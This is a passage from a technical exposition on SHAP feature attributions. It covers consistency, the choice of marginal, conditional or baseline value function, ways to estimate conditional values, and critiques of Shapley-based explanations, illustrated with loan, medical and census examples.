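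The later paper reports the same failure for split count, the number of times a tree splits on a feature. Each tree has one split at the top and two below it.

| Measure | Cough, model A | Cough, model B | Fever, model A | Fever, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Saabas's method, same patient | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
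| Split gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In model B, cough has the same effect as fever and adds another 10 points, yet Saabas's method, gain and split count all rank it below fever. The mean absolute SHAP value ranks the two correctly, as does permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows when a feature's values are shuffled among the cases. However, consistency alone doesn't guarantee the rise in the mean absolute SHAP value, because it applies to signed values for one patient at a time.

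Gain can change even when the model's outputs do not. *The SHAPforxgboost package* (2019), a guide to software for plotting SHAP values, trains XGBoost twice on the four cases of model A, swapping the two data columns between runs. Both trees compute the same function, but cough accounts for two-thirds of the total gain in the first and one-third in the second, because XGBoost breaks the tie between the symptoms by column order. The mean absolute SHAP value is 20 for each symptom in both trees.

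If a feature makes the same marginal contributions in two models, consistency gives it the same attribution in both. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for models that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance. This holds only if the value function depends on the model's outputs and the data, not on how a particular tree arranges its splits.

### When a stronger effect gets a smaller share

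In a linear model with independent features, doubling a feature's coefficient and leaving everything else the same doubles the size of its SHAP value. If the coefficient is positive and the feature is below its average, the SHAP value is negative, so doubling the coefficient lowers it further. Informal accounts usually overlook this case and say that making a feature more important never lowers its SHAP value. DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the documentation of a commercial machine-learning product, gives the doubled coefficient as an example, which is correct for the size of the SHAP value but not always for the value itself.

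The same thing happens to a patient with neither symptom in the example above. The SHAP value for cough falls from −10 in model A to −15 in model B, because not having a cough now puts the patient further below the average. Consistency permits this because its condition fails here, as the marginal contributions of the cough feature fall from −20 and 0 in model A to −25 and −5 in model B.

The size of a SHAP value can also shrink when a model becomes more sensitive to the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with two functions of two independent features. The first feature, $x$, is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the second, $y$, is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The functions are

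$$f_1=\sqrt{x}+y,\qquad f_2=x+y.$$

The slope in $x$, which is the rate at which the output rises as $x$ rises, is never more than one-half for $f_1$ in this range, and is always 1 for $f_2$. So $f_2$ is at least twice as sensitive to $x$ everywhere. Now consider the input $x=2$, $y=2$. Since each function is a sum and the features are independent, the SHAP value for $x$ is its own term minus the average of that term:

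$$\phi_x(f_1)=\sqrt{2}-\frac{1+\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3}}{3}\approx 0.032,\qquad \phi_x(f_2)=2-\frac{1+2+3}{3}=0.$$

The attribution falls from about 0.032 in $f_1$ to zero in $f_2$. It is the average difference in output between the input and each possible background value of $x$. Against $x=1$, the difference grows from 0.414 to 1. Against $x=3$, it goes from −0.318 to −1, and against $x=2$ it is zero in both cases. Both nonzero differences are larger in magnitude in $f_2$, but they cancel exactly, whereas in $f_1$ they leave a small positive remainder.

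This does not contradict the theorem, because the example does not meet its condition. Whether or not $y$ is already known, learning $x$ adds 0.032 to the expected output of $f_1$ and nothing to that of $f_2$, so the marginal contributions of $x$ fall from $f_1$ to $f_2$. Consistency requires the result that looks wrong. With $f_2$ as the first model and $f_1$ as the second, the condition holds for both coalitions, so the share of $x$ in $f_1$ must be at least as large as its share in $f_2$.

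The example does violate a different property, which Sundararajan and Najmi also call strong monotonicity. If a feature's slope is never negative in one model and is at least as large everywhere in a second, this property requires the size of the feature's attribution to be at least as large in the second. That is closer to what most people would mean by a stronger effect. Their general objection is that people naturally read the axioms as statements about the model, when the axioms hold for the value function. This is a fair warning about consistency, because its condition refers to averages over the background data, which nobody can see from the model alone.

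A developer can work out the result in advance, though, if the change adds a term that depends on only one feature and the explanation draws values for absent features without regard to the present ones. The term has its value for this input when the feature is present, and its average over the background data when the feature is absent. Every marginal contribution of the feature, and therefore its SHAP value, changes by the term's value minus its average. The extra points for cough average 5, so the SHAP value rises by 5 for patients who cough and falls by 5 for those who don't. Replacing $\sqrt{x}$ with $x$ adds 0.586 at $x=2$ but 0.618 on average, which accounts for the fall of 0.032.

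The slope version does hold if the explanation uses a single reference input. Each marginal contribution is then the change in output when the feature moves from its reference value to its actual value, and a steeper slope throughout that range makes the change larger in the same direction. For instance, with $x=1$ as the reference, the attribution for $x$ rises from 0.414 to 1.

### Other kinds of agreement

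Lundberg and colleagues argue in the fever-and-cough paper that nobody can reliably compare attributions without consistency. Comparing two features in one model takes more than that, because consistency only compares a feature with itself in another model. The fixed-order rule, for instance, is consistent but can rank one of two interchangeable features above the other. For the Shapley value, the difference between two features' shares is

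$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\right].$$

Feature $i$ is thus guaranteed to rank at least as high as $j$ if, for every coalition containing neither, adding $i$ contributes at least as much to the output as adding $j$. In model B, the expected output is 50 if only the cough is known and 45 if only the fever is known, and the difference of 5 equals the gap between their SHAP values of 35 and 30. In models with more features, $i$ will often contribute more than $j$ to some coalitions and less to others. The ranking then depends on how the Shapley formula weights the coalitions, and consistency does not guarantee that the ranking is correct.

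Judging whether a ranking of features is correct also requires a standard from outside the Shapley formula. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes that a feature's score should be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant to the prediction. Ordinary SHAP scores can violate this standard, so the paper replaces the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. Both the original and the corrected scores are consistent, so consistency is not a reason to prefer either.

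Consistency compares two models on the same input, so it does not guarantee that one model's explanations will be similar for similar inputs. Suppose a decision tree adds ten points to an applicant's score once debt exceeds 40% of income. Two otherwise identical applicants, at 39.9% and 40.1%, then score ten points apart, and local accuracy requires the sums of their SHAP values to differ by ten points too. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) lists several stability requirements for explanations and finds that SHAP can meet three of them only under restrictive assumptions, including a smooth model and a continuous distribution of background data. Decision trees are not smooth because their outputs change in steps.

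Consistency is also separate from repeatability, which is the agreement between repeated runs on the same model and input. The theorem concerns exact Shapley values, but many programs estimate them from random samples. If the estimates for cough were off by up to 4 points, a program might report 34 for model A and 31 for model B, even though the exact value rises from 30 to 35. A repeatable method can also be inconsistent. Saabas's method uses no random sampling, so it returns the same numbers every time for a given tree and patient, and the drop from 40 to 25 appears in every run.

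Retraining a model usually raises some marginal contributions and lowers others, and then consistency does not constrain the result. Suppose a hospital retrains model A on newer records, and the new model outputs 0 for neither symptom, 20 for fever only, 40 for cough only and 80 for both. The patient with both symptoms still scores 80. But the cough now adds 25 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, instead of 20 and 40. Its SHAP value falls from 30 to 27.5, while the fever's falls from 30 to 17.5 and the base value rises from 20 to 35. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor would see a different explanation for the same prediction.

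The Shapley formula limits how far exact SHAP values can move between models. If two models' outputs differ by at most one point for every possible input, and the background data stay the same, each coalition's worth changes by at most one point. Each marginal contribution, and therefore each SHAP value, can then change by at most two points. Similar accuracy on past cases does not establish that the outputs are this close, because two models can predict equally well overall and still disagree about many individual inputs.

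Offline and online explanations are meant to use the same model, but their inputs or background data may differ. The proof of consistency applies to any two value functions, including two for the same model. Both of debt's marginal contributions are smaller with the four past applicants as background data than with the clean reference file, so its share must also be smaller. A more exact calculation therefore cannot make the website's explanation agree with the auditor's.

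## What it means for a feature to be absent

The website filled in absent features from one clean file, and the auditor used past applicants. Lundberg and Lee's rule takes the expected output given the known features, so unlike the other two methods, it averages only over people who share those features with the applicant.

In the formulas below, $x$ is the input to explain, $S$ is a coalition of present features, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. The reference input is $r$, and $Z$ is a random row of the background data. The expression $f(x_S,r_{\bar S})$ is the model's output when the present features take their values from $x$ and the absent ones take theirs from $r$.

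| Value function | Formula | Where the absent values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $v(S)=f(x_S,\,r_{\bar S})$ | The reference input |
| Marginal | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,\,Z_{\bar S})]$ | All background rows |
| Conditional | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid Z_S=x_S]$ | Only the rows that match $x$ on the present features |

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

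Conditional values for the refused applicant cannot be computed from the four past applicants, because none of them had missed a payment. Suppose the lender uses eight past applicants instead. Two had high debt and a missed payment and scored 3 each, two had only high debt and scored 1 each, and four had neither and scored 0 each, so the base value is 1.

| Value function | Neither known | Debt known | Missed payment known | Both known | SHAP value, debt | SHAP value, missed payment |
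|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, clean file | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Marginal, eight applicants | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Conditional, eight applicants | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last two rows use the same records but differ because high debt and missed payments are correlated in those records. To value the missed payment alone, the marginal calculation puts a missed payment into all eight records. Four then score 3 and four score 1, for an average of 2. The conditional calculation uses only the two applicants who actually missed a payment. Both also had high debt, so the average is already 3, and adding the debt afterwards doesn't change it.

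### When the versions agree

A marginal SHAP value is the average of the baseline SHAP values computed with each background row as the reference. Against the four applicants with neither problem, debt and the missed payment get 1.5 each. Against the two with high debt only, debt gets 0 and the missed payment gets 2. Against the two who match the refused applicant, both get 0. Averaged over all eight, debt gets 0.75 and the missed payment gets 1.25, as in the table.

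The marginal and conditional versions coincide when the features are independent, because the present features then carry no information about the absent ones. Shuffling each column of the background data separately does not create this agreement. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model that multiplies two 0-or-1 features, which always match and equal 1 in half of the cases. The average output is 0.5, but shuffling the columns lowers it to 0.25. In the loan example, shuffling would lower the base value from 1 to 0.875.

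For a linear model, the average output over many rows equals the output for the average row. The marginal version therefore gives the same result as a baseline version that uses the feature averages as its reference. The attribution to feature $i$ is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, even if the features are dependent.

The baseline version is also a limiting case of the conditional one. Suppose each feature independently has its reference value almost always and the applicant's value very rarely. Then, whichever features are known, the others almost certainly have their reference values, as the baseline version assumes. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that a suitable distribution exists for every input and reference. Choosing a value function therefore means choosing the distribution that absent features come from.

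Young's theorem makes the division in each row of the loan table unique, but it gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

Sundararajan and Najmi tried to narrow the choice by stating axioms about the model instead of the value function. They require, for example, that a feature the model never uses gets zero, that a change of units makes no difference, and that if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's share does not fall either. Only the baseline version satisfies these requirements along with linearity, symmetry, efficiency and some technical conditions. Someone still has to choose the reference input, and the requirement about rising features could be replaced with one that makes shares proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. That leads to integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along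 a straight line from the reference to the input. For the cube of $x_1+x_2$ at $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$, the baseline version gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Sundararajan and Najmi base their main objection to the conditional version on a model that squares one feature, $y$, and ignores the other, $x$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a very small probability.

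| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | Output $y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5 and the output for $x=y=5$ is 25, so the explanation divides a difference of about 22.5 between the two features. Only one row has $x=5$, and $y$ is also 5 in that row. Knowing $x$ therefore raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25, as knowing $y$ does, and whichever feature comes second adds nothing. Each feature gets half of 22.5, or 11.25, even though the model does not use $x$. The marginal version gives 22.5 to $y$ and zero to $x$.

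This result is consistent with the null-player axiom, because $x$ adds 22.5 to the value function when it comes first. But a compliance officer who reads the axiom as a claim about the model could see the 11.25 and wrongly conclude that the model uses a prohibited feature.

Another of their examples shows how far the two readings can differ. The model is $100x+y$, and the pairs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely. At $x=1$, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional SHAP value for $y$ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so conditioning on $y=0$ raises the expected value of $x$, while conditioning on $y=1$ lowers it.

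Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity. They add a model that returns $x$ to the one that returns $y^2$. The combined output at $x=y=5$ is 30 and its average is 3.5, so the conditional version gives each feature half of the difference, or 13.25. But they explain each separate model using only the feature it contains, so $y$ gets 22.5 from the $y^2$ model and nothing from the $x$ model. The mismatch comes from changing the list of players. With both features as players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from the $y^2$ model and 2 from the $x$ model, for a total of 13.25. Additivity therefore holds when the players stay the same, but an analyst who explains each tree in an ensemble using only that tree's features would break it.

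The same dependence on the list of features appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on American health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index. When they included it in the explanation, the marginal version assigned it zero importance, while the conditional version gave it some credit because it correlates with the other features, and reduced their relative importance.

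The problem is more extreme when every value in the explained input is unique in the data. Any one feature then identifies the row, so the first feature in each order gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the rest get nothing. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Continuous measurements often have unique values. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. A tiny amount of noise in the data made all ten conditional SHAP values identical. Averaging over similar rows instead of exact matches avoids this, but the result then depends on how similar the rows have to be.

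### Explaining the model or the data

Lundberg and Lee's definition used conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so their software used marginal averages instead, assuming that the features were independent. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) aimed to remove that assumption. They argue that real features are very rarely independent, and that a coalition's worth should be the best estimate of the prediction given the known features.

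In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the marginal value function, which had been treated as an approximation to the conditional one, was the right definition. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers fed into the program. In the world, high debt may cause missed payments, or a lost job may cause both. Inside the program, the input numbers are the only causes of the output. The marginal value function measures the effect of an input by setting it to the value in question and leaving the other inputs with their usual distribution, as in an experiment. This requires no knowledge of causes in the world. Suppose a lender stores each debt in both pounds and dollars, and the model uses only the pounds. Changing the dollar figure doesn't affect the output, so the marginal version gives it zero credit, while the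 conditional version splits the credit equally between the two figures.

Aas and colleagues show how much the choice between conditional and marginal estimates can matter. They explained a mortgage default model with 28 features of customers' bank transactions, which they sorted into twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional estimate lowered it most under the marginal one. They trusted the conditional estimate more because it had been more accurate in simulations.

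Those simulations cannot settle the dispute, because they measured every method's error against the true conditional values. Janzing and colleagues instead tested both versions on linear models and took the marginal version's own formula, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, as the correct answer, so each side showed that its method better estimates the quantity it prefers.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal version for someone refused a loan, who wants to know how the lender's model works. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the online lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by each version's SHAP values, and replaced up to ten of them in turn with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. The test favours that version, because in a linear model a feature's marginal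 SHAP value is exactly the change from replacing the feature with its average. But the test is close to what an applicant might ask, and the conditional ranking led to replacing some features that the model hardly used.

A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated this case using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and an artificial response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. They then got similar results with marginal values by fitting an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. This took seconds, while estimating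 the conditional values took six hours. So even when the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model may be a better solution than changing the value function.

Neither the marginal nor the conditional version follows cause and effect in the real world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a salary model that uses age, education and seniority. A degree can lead to a more senior post, which the marginal version ignores. The conditional version accounts for this, but it also changes the expected age, as if a degree made people older. The paper's alternative is based on what would happen if someone actually changed the person's education, and it needs a diagram of which features cause which.

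### Inputs that do not occur

The marginal version runs the model on mixed inputs that may not resemble any real case. None of the eight past applicants combined a missed payment with low debt, yet the marginal calculation scored four such inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to avoid the marginal version. A complex model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still enter the SHAP values.

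Suppose the lender has a second model that gives 3 points for any missed payment, with or without high debt, and otherwise matches the first. The two models agree on all eight past applicants and on the refused one. In both models, the conditional SHAP values are 0.5 for debt and 1.5 for the missed payment. The marginal values change from 0.75 and 1.25 in the first model to 0.25 and 1.75 in the second. Frye and colleagues show that this difference is general, since conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data.

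Defenders of the marginal version can reply that the two models differ. If someone with low debt and a missed payment applies for a loan, the first model gives 1 point and the lender approves it, while the second gives 3 points and the lender refuses. Only the marginal values can reflect this difference. The reply is good when the mixed inputs are rare but possible, as they are here. It is weaker when they are impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, because the model's output for such a person will never affect anyone.

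Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the correct explanation from how they had generated the data. Each record had 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden yes-or-no value. In 1% of the records, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five largest SHAP values. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test with very little noise, and two-thirds failed with the most noise. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal calculation mixes values from different records, and mixing two normal records often produces a combination that looks like an outlier. This test is better evidence than a comparison with either side's formula, although what makes a record unusual is partly a question about the data.

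The two versions also measure different things when used to investigate discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict high incomes, then adjusted it so that changing a person's recorded sex hardly affected the output. The adjusted model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The marginal version gave sex a global importance of zero in the adjusted model, while the conditional version gave similar results for both models. The marginal zero correctly indicates that the adjusted model does not use recorded sex, but it is not evidence that men and women now receive different predictions less often, since other features had taken over the same role. The conditional value reflects the role of those features, but it cannot distinguish direct use of a feature from use of its correlates. An investigator needs both values, or a direct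 comparison of the predictions for men and women.

For the refused applicant, the marginal version is better because the explanation should describe how the lender's model used the application. The lender should still check whether the mixed inputs are plausible, and could treat closely related columns as a single feature so that they are never mixed.

### Estimating conditional values

A marginal calculation needs only background rows and access to the model. A conditional one needs an average for every coalition over rows that match the input, and exact matches run out after a few features. One solution is to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. If $\mu$ contains their averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, the expected values of the absent features are

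$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S).$$

If two features are linearly related, with average 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the expected value of one given the other is 0.9 times the other's value. If a model returns the first feature and ignores the second, and both equal 1, the conditional SHAP values are 0.55 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

When the data are far from normal, Aas and colleagues weight the background rows by their similarity to the input. A row at distance $D$, measured only on the present features, gets the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. When $\sigma$ is small, the estimates depend on a few close rows and are noisy. As $\sigma$ grows, the weights become more equal and the result approaches the marginal version. Similar rows are hard to find when many features are present, so their best method used the weights for coalitions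 of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones. In a simulation with ten skewed features, its average error was 0.199, compared with 1.182 for the marginal calculation and 1.181 for the TreeSHAP algorithm of the time, which was meant to handle some dependence.

Another approach estimates the conditional average without modelling the distribution. This average is the prediction that minimises the squared error, so one can estimate it by training a regression to predict the model's output from the present features alone. Frye and colleagues trained one neural network for all coalitions, with a special code for absent values. They tested it on survey data about drug use with ten yes-or-no features, where exact matches were available. The network's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the minimum of 0.0436. A network that generated the absent values had an error of 0.0536,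 and the marginal version had an error of 0.0634.

Those errors, called $\mathrm{MSE}_v$, measure the gap between the model's actual output and the estimated worth of each coalition, averaged over coalitions and test inputs. Calculating them does not require the true conditional values, which are unknown for most real data. Even perfect estimates would not bring $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ to zero, because a few known features do not determine the prediction. Olsen and colleagues point out that it can therefore rank the methods but not show how far the best one is from the optimum. They compared six classes of methods and found that assuming a particular distribution works best if the assumption is nearly right. Otherwise, they recommend either generating the absent values or using a regression of the same type as the model, such as a tree-based regression for a tree-based model.

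Training a separate regression for every coalition was usually more accurate than training one for all of them, but 14 features require 16,382 regressions. Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoided this training in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples and the new rows and predicts without further training, so they only had to give it the relevant columns for each coalition.

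The first experiment used eight simulated, normally distributed features with four levels of correlation, so that the true SHAP values could be calculated. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods, but methods that assumed a normal distribution were more accurate still because the features were normally distributed. The second experiment used the same real datasets and models as the earlier comparison.

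| Dataset | Features | Type of model | Marginal | Best earlier method | TabPFN, one regression per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, without sex | 7 | Smooth | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, with sex | 8 | Smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Smooth | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Red wine | 11 | Trees | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income | 14 | Trees | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

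TabPFN had the best score for all three smooth models, by small margins. Olsen and Christensen describe its results for the two tree-based models as slightly worse than the best. That description is fair for the census data, but for the wine data TabPFN's score is much closer to the marginal version's than to the best score, which came from random forests.

The savings in time were larger. On the census data, TabPFN took about three days and the best earlier method took 35, though the times are not directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier method ran on ordinary processors. TabPFN averages eight predictions by default, and using just one cut the time to about 11 hours with almost the same score.

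Olsen and Christensen also tried to save time by giving TabPFN the complete table once and marking the absent features as missing in the new rows. Scores were very poor, above 5 on the abalone data with the sex feature excluded, probably because the artificial datasets used to train TabPFN rarely had whole columns missing. Adding examples with the same features missing brought the best score down to 1.163, slightly better than any earlier method. However, TabPFN's limit of 50,000 examples left few for each coalition, and the larger tables made it much slower.

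## Whether a fair share is a good explanation

A refused applicant probably does not want to know how to divide three points fairly. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused, and perhaps what to do about it. Advocates of SHAP often move from the uniqueness of the Shapley value straight to the conclusion that SHAP values are the right explanation. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

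1. It makes sense to divide the difference between a prediction and the base value among the features.
2. The value function gives each coalition the worth that matters for the user's question.
3. A good division satisfies the Shapley axioms, and only the Shapley value does.
4. A feature's share in a good division is what the user wants to know about that feature.

The uniqueness theorem proves only the second half of premise 3. The first half, that a good division must satisfy the axioms, is a matter of judgement, and there are reasonable objections to symmetry and additivity. Someone who accepts all the axioms still needs the other premises. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that nobody has proved that Shapley values capture any specific property of explanations.

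### Dividing a product

Premise 1 is easy to accept for a model that adds up a separate term for each feature. It is harder to accept for a model that multiplies them. Kumar and colleagues consider the product of $d$ independent features that each average zero. A coalition's worth is then

$$v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S}\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

If any feature is absent, its average of zero makes the product zero. Only the full coalition has a nonzero value, so this is a unanimity game multiplied by the prediction. Every feature therefore receives $f(x)/d$, regardless of its own value.

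Suppose a model multiplies two features, with values of 10 and 0.5. The output is 5, and each feature gets a SHAP value of 2.5. But raising the first feature by one unit adds only 0.5 to the output, while raising the second by one unit adds 10. Kumar and colleagues conclude that SHAP values are as uninformative for such models as an equal split would be for a linear model.

The equal split has some justification, since the expected output is zero unless both values are known, and doubling either value doubles the output. But a product contains no separate amounts that belong to each feature, so the shares depend mostly on the averages that the values are compared with. If both features averaged 1 instead of zero, the base value would be 1 and the SHAP values would be 6.75 and −2.75.

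Kumar and colleagues also object that people do not usually divide credit among causes. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. Lipton argued that temperature is the better explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If a beetle with all three causes is compared with a reference case that has none, the Shapley value divides the credit as in the glove game, giving two-thirds to temperature and one-sixth to each mutation. It therefore ranks the causes as Lipton would, but still gives the mutations a third of the credit between them.

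### Averages and guarantees

The usual value functions are based on the model's average output, or on its output for a reference case. Someone who asks why a model made a decision may instead want to know which facts were enough to settle it. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) define this idea precisely in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. A set of features is sufficient if their present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

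Their main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The same function could describe a lender that sends an application for manual review if the applicant is new and exactly one of three warning signs is present. A new applicant with no warning signs would not be sent for review. Being new is irrelevant to this decision, because the lender would not review an existing customer without warning signs either.

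Three of the sixteen combinations lead to a review, so the base value is 0.1875 if all combinations are equally likely. The SHAP value is 0.1719 for being new and −0.1198 for the absence of each warning sign. Being new, the irrelevant feature, therefore has the largest SHAP value in absolute terms. Yet making the applicant an existing customer would not change the decision, whereas adding any one warning sign would.

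The calculation still describes the averages correctly. Only new applicants go to review, so learning that someone is new doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the positive sign does not justify the ranking, because being new plays no part in producing or reversing this decision. A careful reader could still learn from the sign that being new counted towards a review, but ranking by absolute value discards the sign.

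Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for about 10% of all inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for about 0.16%. They also prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three.

Most of the functions look nothing like a model a lender would train, so these figures are not failure rates for real models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports a non-negligible rate of the same kind of misranking in two publicly available decision trees. That result is more relevant to practice, but two trees are a small sample.

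Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, propose a new value function to use in the Shapley formula:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the same prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For numerical outputs, "the same" means within a chosen tolerance. A feature's new score is provably zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the review example, a coalition has a value of 1 only if it contains all three warning signs, so each sign scores one-third and being new scores zero.

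They also show that using a fixed reference input does not avoid the problem. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$, and otherwise returns $2x_2$. The explained input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). The first feature adds 1 if it enters first and subtracts 1 if it enters second, so its baseline SHAP value is zero. The second feature gets the whole difference of 1 between the two outputs, even though the first feature alone guarantees the output being explained. The new scores are 1 for the first feature and zero for the second.

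*The Explanation Game* (2025), which implements the new scores, attributes the flaws entirely to the old value function. The critics' own remedy therefore requires rejecting premise 2 but not premise 3.

The new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the decision, or how far a prediction is from the average. They can also be much harder to compute than ordinary SHAP values. For some classifiers whose SHAP values can be calculated quickly and exactly, Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute, which means no known method is fast in every case. Other scores that respect relevance have a similar problem. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) notes that the number of minimal sufficient sets can be exponential.

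Létoffé and colleagues propose a compromise that needs less computation. It replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. They tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in all. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the compromise did so for none. The compromise still averages over inputs, so it does not guarantee correct rankings for other models.

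### Predicting the effect of a change

Even with a suitable value function, premise 4 fails if the user wants to know what would change the prediction. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, and its average output is zero. A person with $x=1$ scores 2, so the SHAP value for $x$ is +2. Since $x$ is above average and its SHAP value is positive, this person might try to raise $x$ further. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change in $x$ would lower it.

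Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result, which covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties with a marginal or baseline value function. With a conditional value function it may not be linear, because it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does.

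The theorem concerns a user who tries to infer, from the attributions alone, how the output changes when one feature moves within some range around its current value. It assumes that the background data include values of the feature outside that range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

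Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let specificity be the probability of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1.

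The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. For example, suppose a risk score depends only on debt as a percentage of income. The applicant is at 40%, and the two people in the background data are at 20% and 60%. Two models give scores of 1 at 20%, 3 at 40% and 3 at 60%. In both, the SHAP value for debt is 1, which is the applicant's score of 3 minus the average background score of 2. But between 35% and 45%, the score rises from 2.5 to 3.5 in one model and falls from 3.5 to 2.5 in the other. The SHAP value doesn't reflect this difference because its calculation uses only the scores at 20%, 40% and 60%.

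Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three practical questions: whether the output responds to small changes in a feature, whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better result (known as recourse), and whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that this inference needs further assumptions.

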